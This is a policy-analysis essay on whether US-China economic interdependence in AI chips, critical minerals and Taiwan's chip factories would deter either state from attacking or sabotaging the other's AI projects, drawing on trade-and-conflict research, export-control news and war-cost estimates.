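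The best recent evidence for the liberal side comes from aviation. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 1962 to 2014, when better aircraft made it cheaper to send goods by air. Pairs of countries gained far more from this if the air route between them was much shorter than the sea route. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, while a plane flies less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so they gained little. Politicians did not choose these differences, so if the pairs that gained most also became more peaceful, trade is a likely cause.

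In *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Christopher Meissner and Philip Luck describe a study, co-written by Meissner, which found that doubling the trade between two countries reduced their risk of military conflict by about 30 per cent. The increase in trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals. The researchers got the same result from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia.

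A 30 per cent reduction is substantial, but it applies to a small risk. Thoenig's figures imply that there have been about 14 militarised disputes a year for every 10,000 pairs of countries since 1816. At that rate, doubling trade would prevent about four of them. When one country is deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project, the two are at far greater risk of conflict than the average pair, and nobody knows whether trade would reduce that risk by the same proportion.

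### Tests that follow the supply chain

Ordinary trade figures give a shipment of T-shirts the same weight as a shipment of chip-making machines of equal value. Several recent studies try to correct this by following goods through the supply chain. Wesseler (2024) measures dependence by how much one country contributes to another's real wages, including through the parts and materials that its industries use. He uses the difference between air and sea distances, much as Feng and colleagues do, to show that larger gains from trade bring two countries politically closer. He also finds that dependence is associated with fewer sanctions and military disputes, but he does not claim that dependence is the cause.

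*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* compares international crises to see which escalated. It argues that supply-chain trade should deter escalation far more than other trade, because a conqueror cannot capture the foreign inputs that a strategic industry needs. A recent article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, similarly reports from its authors' own study that what countries trade matters more than how much, especially where a good has no substitute. Both use the Taiwanese chip industry as their main example.

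If they are right, the total value of trade between the United States and China is a poor predictor of restraint. But the argument was about wars of conquest. A state that wanted to destroy a chip factory would not care that it couldn't run the factory afterwards, though losing the chips might deter it.

Thoenig instead calculates what a war would cost. He assumes a conventional war between equals that reduces each country's productivity by 8 per cent, nearly ends trade between them and slightly disrupts trade with everyone else. In his simplified formula, each percentage point of a country's spending that goes on imports from its enemy adds about 0.46 points to the cost of the war. Each point that goes on imports from third countries subtracts about 0.05, because these goods soften the damage at home. If the two countries' costs add up to more than 16.3 per cent of consumption, negotiators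 in the model always reach a settlement. Below that level, the chance of a settlement falls with the square of the combined cost.

For 2018, Thoenig puts the cost of a war at 7.9 per cent of consumption for China and 10 per cent for the United States. These sum to 17.9, which by his formula means the two should always settle. Most of the total comes from the assumed damage to productivity. Trade between them contributes only about 4 points, but without those points the sum would be about 13.9 and the chance of settling a dispute would fall to 73 per cent, his figure for India and Pakistan.

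These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Thoenig chose the level of 16.3 to match the spread of his estimated costs, not the frequency of actual wars. He also assumes that leaders have no political or moral preference between war and peace.

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply a more detailed version, which includes trade in parts and materials, to the United States and China. They find that growing trade after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 made war more costly for the two countries together, and so less likely, but also moved bargaining power towards China because American dependence grew faster. In the mid-1990s China was in effect making concessions worth 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace, and by 2015 these had disappeared.

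The paper then simulates decoupling, the deliberate reduction of economic ties, by raising American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States would lose less in a war and concede less to avoid one, but war would become more likely because both sides would have less reason for restraint. On *The Safety Paradox*, from the economics podcast VoxTalks, Méjean estimated that raising the tariff by 20 percentage points increases the probability of war by 2 per cent. In the model, however, if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is already below about 60 per cent, the United States does better to prepare for the break with higher tariffs than the economic gains alone would justify.

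This trade-off also applies to threats against AI projects, which the paper does not discuss. A state that decouples from its rival can threaten it more credibly, and for the same reason it is more likely to carry out the threat.

### Wars that trade did not prevent

Britain was Germany's largest export market when the two went to war in 1914, and critics have cited this against Angell ever since. Realists say that the German government feared Russia's growing power and that no volume of exports could outweigh that fear. Angell's defenders reply that he called war futile, not impossible, and that the losses proved him right. Glick and Taylor estimate, as Thoenig reports, that lost trade added substantially to the cost of both world wars, raising that of the second by about a third.

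Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu offered a better defence in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012). They point out that the war began in the Balkans and eastern Europe, where economic ties were weak, and that alliances then drew in the countries that traded heavily. Those countries had settled most earlier crises among themselves without bloodshed, as France and Germany did over Agadir in 1911. On this reading, trade restrained the pairs that traded heavily but not their allies. Copeland puts more weight on German fears that the British, French and Russian empires would close their markets and raw materials to German industry.

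The case shows the risk of looking only at trade between the United States and China. A third state that trades little with the target could also attack an AI project, or a conflict that starts elsewhere could draw both powers in.

**Japan in 1941.** The United States supplied roughly four-fifths of Japan's oil. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in reserve. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor, and it went on to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

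This is the realists' best case, since Japan did what they expect of a dependent state. It also fits Copeland's theory, because Japan had depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States, and attacked only after losing the supply. Liberals can answer that trade cannot restrain a country that has lost it. They can add that the embargo was a response to Japan's own expansion, so the conflict ended the trade, and losing the trade then made the conflict worse.

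On all three readings, the embargo left Japan with less to lose. It may also have shown American resolve, in the way Gartzke, Li and Boehmer describe. But Japan's leaders concluded that they had to fight soon or run out of fuel. A state that cuts off a rival's supplies to make a threat credible may also provoke the rival.

The European Union bought about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021, yet Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. Luck and Meissner list this gas trade among the examples that support the realists, because Europe's dependence gave Russia a means of coercion. Governments had hoped the trade would restrain Russia, but it may have reassured Russian leaders that Europe depended too heavily on their gas to react strongly.

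Liberals can point out that Russia attacked Ukraine rather than its gas customers, and that trade between Russia and Ukraine had been shrinking. Thoenig estimates that a major war with Russia would have reduced Ukraine's consumption by 18 per cent in the mid-1990s but by less than 9 per cent in 2018, mainly because Ukraine had turned to other suppliers. In his model, the chance that the two countries would settle their disputes was 100 per cent until 2014, then fell to 94 per cent by 2018. Liberal theory predicts such a decline, but a 94 per cent chance of peace hardly explains an invasion. The fighting in 2014 also caused some of the later fall in trade.

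Copeland's theory also has trouble explaining Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia had just finished Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline to Germany, which suggests that it expected to keep selling gas. By Copeland's account, that expectation should have made Russia cautious. But Europe had kept buying Russian gas after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so Russian leaders may have expected sales to continue after another attack.

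If so, trade restrains a state only to the extent that the state expects an attack to reduce it. Japan and Russia each had a large trade at stake at some point, but Japan expected hardly any American oil whether or not it attacked, and Russia may have expected to sell gas either way. This is an inference from the cases that none of these authors has tested.

### From wars to sabotage

Even a very large trading relationship gives a government little reason to refrain from attacking a rival's AI project if it expects to keep the attack secret. Current trade also overstates what a government would lose by attacking openly if it expects the rival to cut off its supply of advanced chips anyway.

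The statistical studies cannot show whether trade prevents attacks or shifts them to lower-level forms such as hidden sabotage. A missile strike on a data centre would probably count as a use of force in the Correlates of War data, but espionage and hidden sabotage of a training run would not. If close trading partners gave up missile strikes and sabotaged each other's computers instead, the number of recorded disputes would fall, and researchers would conclude that trade had brought peace.

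Governments do seem to switch between forms of pressure. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* sorts news reports of hostility between countries into fighting, military posture, sanctions and routine diplomacy. It finds that over the past decade governments have steadily replaced military confrontation with economic coercion. The paper does not measure hidden cyberattacks, and governments that turn from force to sanctions may not also turn to sabotage. But its findings suggest that much hostility can remain even when military disputes decline.

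Thoenig's calculations also concern a much larger kind of conflict. Nearly 90 per cent of the combined cost he gives for the United States and China comes from the damage a major war would do to their productivity, and disabling one data centre would not cause that kind of damage. If fear of a wider war didn't restrain the attacker, deterrence would depend mostly on the fear of losing trade, and the attacker would lose much of its trade with the target only if the target or its companies reacted.

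Political disputes can reduce trade even without violence. Thoenig cites a study by Michaels and Zhi of the quarrel between France and the United States over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Trade between the two countries fell by about 9 per cent, although neither government imposed sanctions and nobody expected them to fight. Another study he cites found that countries whose leaders met the Dalai Lama traded less with China the following year. An open cyberattack on a data centre would surely cause more anger than either of these disputes, so the attacker could expect to lose some trade even if the target's government did nothing.

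## How far do the United States and China depend on each other for AI?

China depends on the United States and its allies for the best AI chips, and for much of the software and machinery it would need to make equally good ones. The United States depends on China for refined minerals and for the magnets and batteries that contain them. The value of this trade is modest, but neither country could replace these goods within a year.

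Only some kinds of dependence give a rival leverage. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) calls a good or service a "chokepoint" only if one country or a group of close allies supplies nearly all of it, buyers cannot find substitutes soon, and withholding it hurts the buyers much more than the seller. In early 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, but masks were not a chokepoint, because American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Political scientists call coercion through chokepoints "weaponised interdependence". Fishman thinks "dependence" is the better word, because states prefer to cut ties that only the other side needs.

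### What China needs from the United States and its allies

Nvidia, an American company, has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, according to Fishman. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts its share at 65.5 per cent of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, probably because that ranking includes chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 132,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips that quarter, about 3 per cent of the total, and four American companies, including Nvidia, shipped the rest. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so neither China nor the United States could replace them alone.

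Nvidia's software is also hard to replace. Developers have written AI programs for its CUDA platform for well over a decade, and a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest much of its code. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) describes CUDA as a continuing source of Nvidia's strength in China.

China could avoid Nvidia by making better chips itself, but it would still need other foreign suppliers. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, sell most of the software for designing advanced chips, and all three do much of their work in the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which need more steps and spoil more chips.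 High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Washington therefore needs Dutch and South Korean help to keep restricting China's access to this technology. Kelly and Hirson warn in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* that these partners would be harder to persuade if the United States relaxed its own controls to sell more to China.

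Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Until the American government restricted such deals in November 2026, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, expected overseas rental to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. It expected smuggled chips to supply another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

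Smuggling may have mattered more in the past. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. If that is roughly right, official sales figures greatly understate how much China relies on Nvidia.

### What the United States needs from China

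China is strongest in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National, and it made an even larger share of finished permanent magnets. Data centres use these magnets in hard drives and cooling fans.

China also produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025 and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates reported in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium is used in power electronics and fast optical links, and graphite in the batteries that keep servers running when the power fails. China mined only 36 per cent of the world's antimony.

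Withholding rare earths would cost China little. Fishman says China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that if the United States lost 30 per cent of its supply of just one rare earth, neodymium, its national income would fall by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. The estimate looks high, since companies would presumably save scarce magnets for their most valuable uses. But even a tenth of that loss would be over 17 times what China earned from these exports.

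American dependence is less clear for batteries and grid equipment. Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. South Korean and Japanese companies make them too, some in American factories, but they often need Chinese graphite and other processed materials. China is also a large producer of transformers, which adjust the voltage of a data centre's power supply. American buyers can get these from South Korea, Mexico and elsewhere, though they often wait years for a large one. A Chinese embargo would probably lengthen the wait but not stop construction.

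China is still exporting critical minerals to the United States under a temporary truce. It has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, and its newest rare-earth controls until 10 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the China specialist Bonnie Glaser notes that exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military.

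### What each side would lose by attacking

If China disabled a group of American data centres, ASML's factories in the Netherlands and TSMC's in Taiwan would keep running. China would directly lose only the computing power that its companies rent in those buildings. If the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre, it would lose even less, because the rare earths it buys from China come from refineries and few American companies rely on data centres there.

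An attack in a third country could harm the attacker more directly. According to Carnegie, American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. A Chinese attack on an American-owned data centre in Malaysia might ruin a Chinese company's training run. The November rules will probably make such cases rarer.

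Retaliation is therefore the main economic danger for both sides, at least in the goods that AI depends on. Mueller doubted threats of retaliation that would hurt the state making them, but withholding rare earths would hurt China little, and withholding chips might not hurt the United States much either. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Nvidia replied that its total revenue would not suffer, because so many other customers were waiting for chips.

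The United States and China differ in how much they could still cut off in retaliation for an attack. The United States already denies China its best chips in peacetime, so it cannot withhold them as punishment, but it could still block rented computing power, design software and spare parts for chip-making machines. China currently sells the minerals that it could cut off. For these goods alone, the United States would therefore probably have more to lose by attacking a Chinese project than China would by attacking an American one. Trade in consumer goods may reverse that balance, since Chinese factories would lose a large market if the United States stopped buying from them.

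The economic ties that expose an attacker to retaliation can also make its attack more damaging, because the victim may need the attacker's goods to rebuild. A company rebuilding a wrecked American data centre would need batteries, magnets and electronics, and China could slow the work by withholding materials for them. A Chinese company would find it even harder to replace thousands of Nvidia chips, especially if it had bought them from smugglers.

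### How both governments are reducing the ties

The United States introduced controls on exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump relaxed them by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed capped shipments to China at half the number of chips sold for use in the United States and required independent laboratories to test the exported chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The American government also collected a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

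Beijing then kept most of the H200 chips out of mainland China. In July it prepared to allow limited purchases, which analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described as temporary relief for companies short of training chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, but each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

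On 16 November the American government issued rules that require a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, far fewer than training a leading model requires. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rules can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving a Chinese customer on that scale.

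Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Officials will decide applications for remote computing case by case, so some rentals may continue. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Chinese companies may still rent computing power in data centres in the United States.

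China was already moving away from American chips before these rules. Domestic companies supplied 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025 and about 64 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC, cited in World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. These percentages measure the number of chips, not computing power, so a weak chip counts as much as an H200. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the finished models. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand and recently raised the price of one model by 60 per cent.

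American efforts on minerals are at an earlier stage. The government has invested in MP Materials, which runs the country's only active rare-earth mine, and in USA Rare Earth. In June 2026 China barred its exporters from sending either company goods with possible military uses, according to China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026). The Pentagon has put about $174 million into an Australian gallium plant. From January 2027 it will widen its restrictions on Chinese minerals in weapons, but an industry association has asked for exemptions because qualifying new suppliers may take up to two years, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*.

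### When could each side do without the other?

The dates below are rough estimates of when each country could get by without the other's supplies, perhaps at a higher price. The dates for AI chips and rare earths draw on published forecasts. The others are guesses based on how long such industries usually take to build.

| Input | Dependent country | Possible date | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
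| Chips for running AI models | China | 2028–2029 | factory capacity |
| Chips for training leading models | China | around 2030 | performance, software and memory |
| EUV lithography | China | 2030s | only ASML has done it commercially |
| Rare earths for essential uses | United States | 2028–2030 | refining and magnet-making |
| Rare earths for the whole economy | United States | mid-2030s | time needed to open mines |
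| Gallium | United States | 2028–2030 | new plants and testing of their output |
| Battery materials | United States | around 2030 | cheap Chinese competition |

The most optimistic dates for ending China's dependence on the United States come from people who expect political pressure to speed up the process. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that the priority is to wean the country off the United States within two to three years. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply 88 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips by 2028. That share would not make China independent, because UBS also expects Chinese output to fall 20 to 30 per cent short of demand in 2027 and 2028. It names memory and advanced factory capacity as the current bottlenecks, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國算力大爆發 國產AI晶片市占2028年上看88％*.

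Forecasts of when the United States will stop depending on Chinese rare earths are further apart. In October 2025 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, promised to end the dependence in 18 to 24 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. Fishman notes that a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, so one begun in 2026 would open in 2035. Projects already under way will finish sooner. To withstand an embargo, the United States needs only enough magnets for weapons, chip-making and the power grid, and it could stockpile some of those magnets.

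Which country ends its dependence first may matter more than when it does so. Kelly and Hirson argue that the truce rests on each side's ability to disrupt the other's supply chains, and that it will weaken if one side removes its vulnerabilities first. If the United States secured its own supply of rare earths while China still needed foreign chips, American threats would become more credible and Chinese threats less so.

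### Should the United States keep China dependent?

American officials disagree about whether to sell China advanced chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has said he wants to get China "addicted" to American technology, while Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has pushed for tighter controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that staying out of the Chinese market helps the company's Chinese competitors.

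Fishman thinks both positions make sense, but for different purposes. To deter China from a future act, such as invading Taiwan, the United States should let Chinese dependence grow and threaten to cut off supplies if China acts. To weaken China's capabilities, it should cut off supplies now. He does not discuss attacks on AI projects, but the same choice arises there. China would have more to lose by sabotaging an American data centre if it relied on American chips, but its AI industry would be weaker without them.

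The case for selling holds only if Beijing lets the dependence grow, and the history of the H200 suggests that it won't. Chinese companies spent $2.4 billion on Nvidia's chips in a quarter, so they clearly want them, but their government left hundreds of thousands in Hong Kong. However, American restrictions seem to help China's chip industry. Shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent after the November announcement because investors expected more demand for domestic chips.

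Selling chips to China gives the United States less leverage than renting out computing power. Chips already in China keep working for years after sales stop, so ending sales would take a long time to do harm, whereas an American company that rents out computing power can end access the same day. For deterrence, it is better to rent Chinese companies computing power in data centres inside the United States. A Chinese attack on American data centres could then disrupt China's own AI developers. The November rules leave this option open, though it would still help those developers build more powerful models.

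The help that American chips give Chinese AI could make an American attack more likely. Suppose, in the invented example, that access to these chips gives China 10 to lose. This would restrain China by raising the chance of disaster at which it would attack from 40 to 60 per cent. But if the chips also sped up Chinese AI, the United States might raise its own estimate of the chance of disaster from 30 to 50 per cent. With little trade at stake, the United States would attack above 40 per cent, so it would now attack.

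Those who favour tight controls can also argue that withholding chips is a much less dangerous way to slow a rival's AI project than sabotage. This option disappears once China can make enough good chips of its own. An American government that still feared Chinese superintelligence would then have fewer peaceful ways to delay it, and would presumably consider violent ones more seriously.

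## Would dependence on Taiwan's chip factories hold back an attack?

A war over Taiwan would be ruinous for both China and the United States, partly because both rely on chips from the island, so each has a strong reason not to start one. This dependence is a much weaker reason not to attack data centres elsewhere, because an attacker can disable those without attacking Taiwan and would lose Taiwanese chips only if the conflict spread.

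### Why the factories are hard to replace

TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These shares cover both old and new types of chip. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in phones, computers and AI systems, at 62 per cent in an analysis republished by Insurance Journal (2026). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that Taiwan makes virtually all of the chips that train and run the leading AI models.

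An AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to its high-bandwidth memory on a single base. TSMC will not have an advanced packaging plant outside Taiwan until about 2029. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, claimed in October 2026 that no other company could yet mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's biggest. Market shares for advanced packaging do not seem to be public.

New factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). It can build faster in Taiwan, where experienced engineers and suppliers are close at hand. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced an extra factory in Tainan that should produce chips in the first half of 2028. But a war might kill or scatter those engineers and suppliers.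 Chipmakers everywhere would also want new machines at the same time, and they would all have to wait for ASML to supply the ones used for EUV lithography.

Countries that lost access to Taiwan's factories would probably wait at least two years for replacements, and perhaps more than four. Competitors couldn't make up for the lost production in the meantime, since Samsung's contract chipmaking business is less than a tenth the size of TSMC's.

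### What a war or a blockade would cost

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, as The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reported. Bloomberg's February 2026 update puts the cost at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent, in the first year, and also models a Chinese blockade of the island.

| Economy | Loss of output in a war | Loss of output in a blockade |
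|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

Several countries that might try to stay out of a war would lose as much as those that took part. South Korea's output would fall by 23 per cent, Japan's by 14.7 per cent, the European Union's by 10.9 per cent, India's by 8 per cent and Britain's by 6.1 per cent.

The war estimate assumes that trade between the United States and China stops, that American allies impose 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, and that fighting disrupts ports from Japan to South-East Asia. China also stops exporting its own chips. Makers of advanced electronics outside China lose 75 per cent of their output, while manufacturers in China run 30 per cent short of chips. The figure for Taiwan is also an assumption, based on losses in other modern wars. In the blockade scenario, the United States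 and China impose 50 per cent tariffs on each other, and output of advanced electronics falls by 60 per cent.

Bloomberg Economics models both scenarios as lasting a year to make them easier to compare, but it thinks a war could plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end well before a year. It assumes that output in chip-using industries falls in line with chip supply. Stockpiles could reduce the losses, whereas a complete halt in those industries would raise the world's loss in a war above 15 per cent. The figure for the United States leaves out a Chinese ban on critical minerals, which would probably follow at once.

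TechSpot cites a 2022 report from the Semiconductor Industry Association which forecast that American output would fall by 11 per cent if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving. That is more than three times Bloomberg's figure for a blockade, so both are rough guides at best.

China loses more than the United States in both of Bloomberg's scenarios, and nearly three times as much in a blockade. Thoenig calculated that the United States would lose more than China from a war, but his formula gives chips no special importance.

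It is hard to tell how much of the loss in a war is due to chips, because Bloomberg estimates two losses for each industry, one from missing chips and one from lost export orders, and counts only the larger. A Chinese carmaker that no longer needed Taiwanese chips would still lose its foreign customers, so its total loss might hardly change. The role of chips is clearer in a blockade, where Bloomberg attributes most of the damage to the chip shortage.

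### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

Many writers call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". The usual argument is that China will not attack because its own manufacturers need the chips, and that the United States would defend the island because American companies need them too.

In their War on the Rocks article *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) think this misdescribes how the shield works. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, its factories would be a reason to invade, because China could reach the technological frontier by capturing them. Oil wells, such as those Japan seized in the Dutch East Indies, produce oil for whoever holds them. But TSMC depends on American design software, Japanese chemicals and ASML's machines, which in turn need German lasers and optics, so China could seize the factories and still be unable to run them.

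Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. Mark Liu, a former chairman of TSMC, similarly said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". ASML and TSMC have also reportedly developed a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely if an invader takes over.

The evidence comes from *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, which uses qualitative comparative analysis. This method sorts cases by the conditions they share and looks for combinations that tend to accompany an outcome, here the escalation of a crisis. It can reveal a pattern, but it does not measure how strongly supply chains deter escalation. The paper uses the chip industry mainly as an illustration. The industry would make a poor test because China did not invade Taiwan in the almost four decades between 1949 and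 TSMC's founding either, so something else must have held it back then.

Pham and Scholten show that the factories are a bad reason for China to invade, but China has other reasons. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that Taiwan's status is above all a political matter for the Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. Being unable to run the factories would not deter a government that wants the island for its own sake. Losing 11 per cent of its output might, but that is the general argument that war is expensive, and it would hold even if TSMC were self-sufficient.

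The testudo argument does not cover an attacker that only wants to destroy the factories. If removing any single link breaks the supply chain, as Pham and Scholten say, an attacker could easily sabotage it, even though conquest would be pointless.

### The factories as a way to halt American AI

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have begun to turn Taiwan's chip factories from a deterrent into a target. The controls keep the best Taiwanese chips from China, so China has less to lose if production stops, while the American lead in AI depends largely on them. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was close to a decisive breakthrough, an attack on Taiwan could both achieve unification and slow American AI.

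They also think China may see its opportunity to attack shrinking. Xi Jinping has ordered his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and the United States is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. An attack between those dates would do more damage to American AI than a later one.

They also list several reasons for doubt. China's economy is fragile, its army has little combat experience, and its leaders may think talk of human-level AI is overblown. China seems more interested in applying AI to robotics and other industries than in racing to build the most powerful model. Its decision to keep most H200 chips out of the mainland in 2026 fits this, since a government desperate to catch up would presumably have let them in.

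China would still have a lot to lose from an attack on Taiwan, despite export controls, because the controls cover only the most advanced chips and Taiwan makes many others. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan's production would remove 31 per cent of the world's supply of less advanced logic chips, which go into cars and home electronics. It also estimates that a blockade would reduce China's output by 8.9 per cent, mostly because of missing chips. The controls have removed only the part of the deterrent that came from China's dependence on Taiwan for AI chips.

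An attack on the factories would also slow American AI only gradually. The chips already in data centres would keep working, so a training run in progress could continue. Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, though they note that the Federal Reserve has called such figures uncertain. On those numbers, the United States would still have about five times China's computing power the day after an attack, and China could close the gap only as fast as its own factories allowed. A government that feared superintelligence within months would therefore gain more by attacking the data centres, though one that feared it within a decade might accept this slow effect.

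A blockade would be a very expensive way for China to slow American AI if that were its only aim. It would reduce China's output by 8.9 per cent and America's by 3.2 per cent, and would slow American AI by an unknown amount. Covert sabotage of a training run would cost almost nothing. Competition over AI therefore seems more likely to affect when China launches an attack it already wanted than to cause one.

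### Would the shield protect data centres elsewhere?

Taiwan matters to someone planning an attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia only if the attack might lead to a war or blockade around the island, or to a decision to cut off supplies.

No published estimate covers this case. Bloomberg's war scenario assumes that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland, so it excludes a missile attack on a data centre in either country. Its figures can still illustrate how the risk of war might affect a decision to attack. Suppose Chinese leaders think that a missile strike on an American data centre has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a war over Taiwan, and that the war would reduce China's output by 11 per cent. The expected loss is then 3.3 per cent of output. If they put the chance at 1 per cent for a covert cyberattack, the expected loss is 0.11 per cent.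 These probabilities are invented, but it is reasonable to think that the real ones also differ widely. Dependence on Taiwan could therefore help to deter missile strikes but do almost nothing to deter covert sabotage.

The United States would also have to consider its dependence on Taiwan before attacking. If it attacked a Chinese data centre, China might respond by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off Nvidia's supply of chips. But a blockade would hurt China more than the United States, so China would be unlikely to impose one over a ruined training run. A blockade is more plausible after a missile strike, because Chinese leaders might then already expect a wider war.

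Governments could also make China's access to chip technology conditional on its not attacking AI infrastructure. A chapter published by Stanford University's Hoover Institution suggests that China's dependence on chip technology from the United States and its partners could help deter forms of coercion other than an attack on Taiwan. Pham and Scholten similarly think that supply chains could discourage measures short of war, provided that governments make clear which actions they would retaliate against and which reversals they would reward. For example, governments could threaten to stop servicing China's chip-making machines if it attacked a data centre. But the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to take part, and they might refuse if nobody could prove who was behind the attack.

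Dependence on Taiwan may even make sabotage of data centres more attractive, because destroying a rival's chips causes a longer delay when chips are scarce. TSMC's most advanced production lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, so a company that lost thousands of chips would have to wait for replacements or outbid other customers.

### Would the United States fight for the chips?

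Taiwan's silicon shield also depends on whether the United States would defend the island, and some American writers argue that chips are not a good enough reason to do so. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that the danger of losing Taiwan's chips is far smaller than the costs and risks of a war between great powers. It recommends easing tensions with Beijing, at least to gain time to find other suppliers. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) also argues that protecting TSMC's factories in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention.

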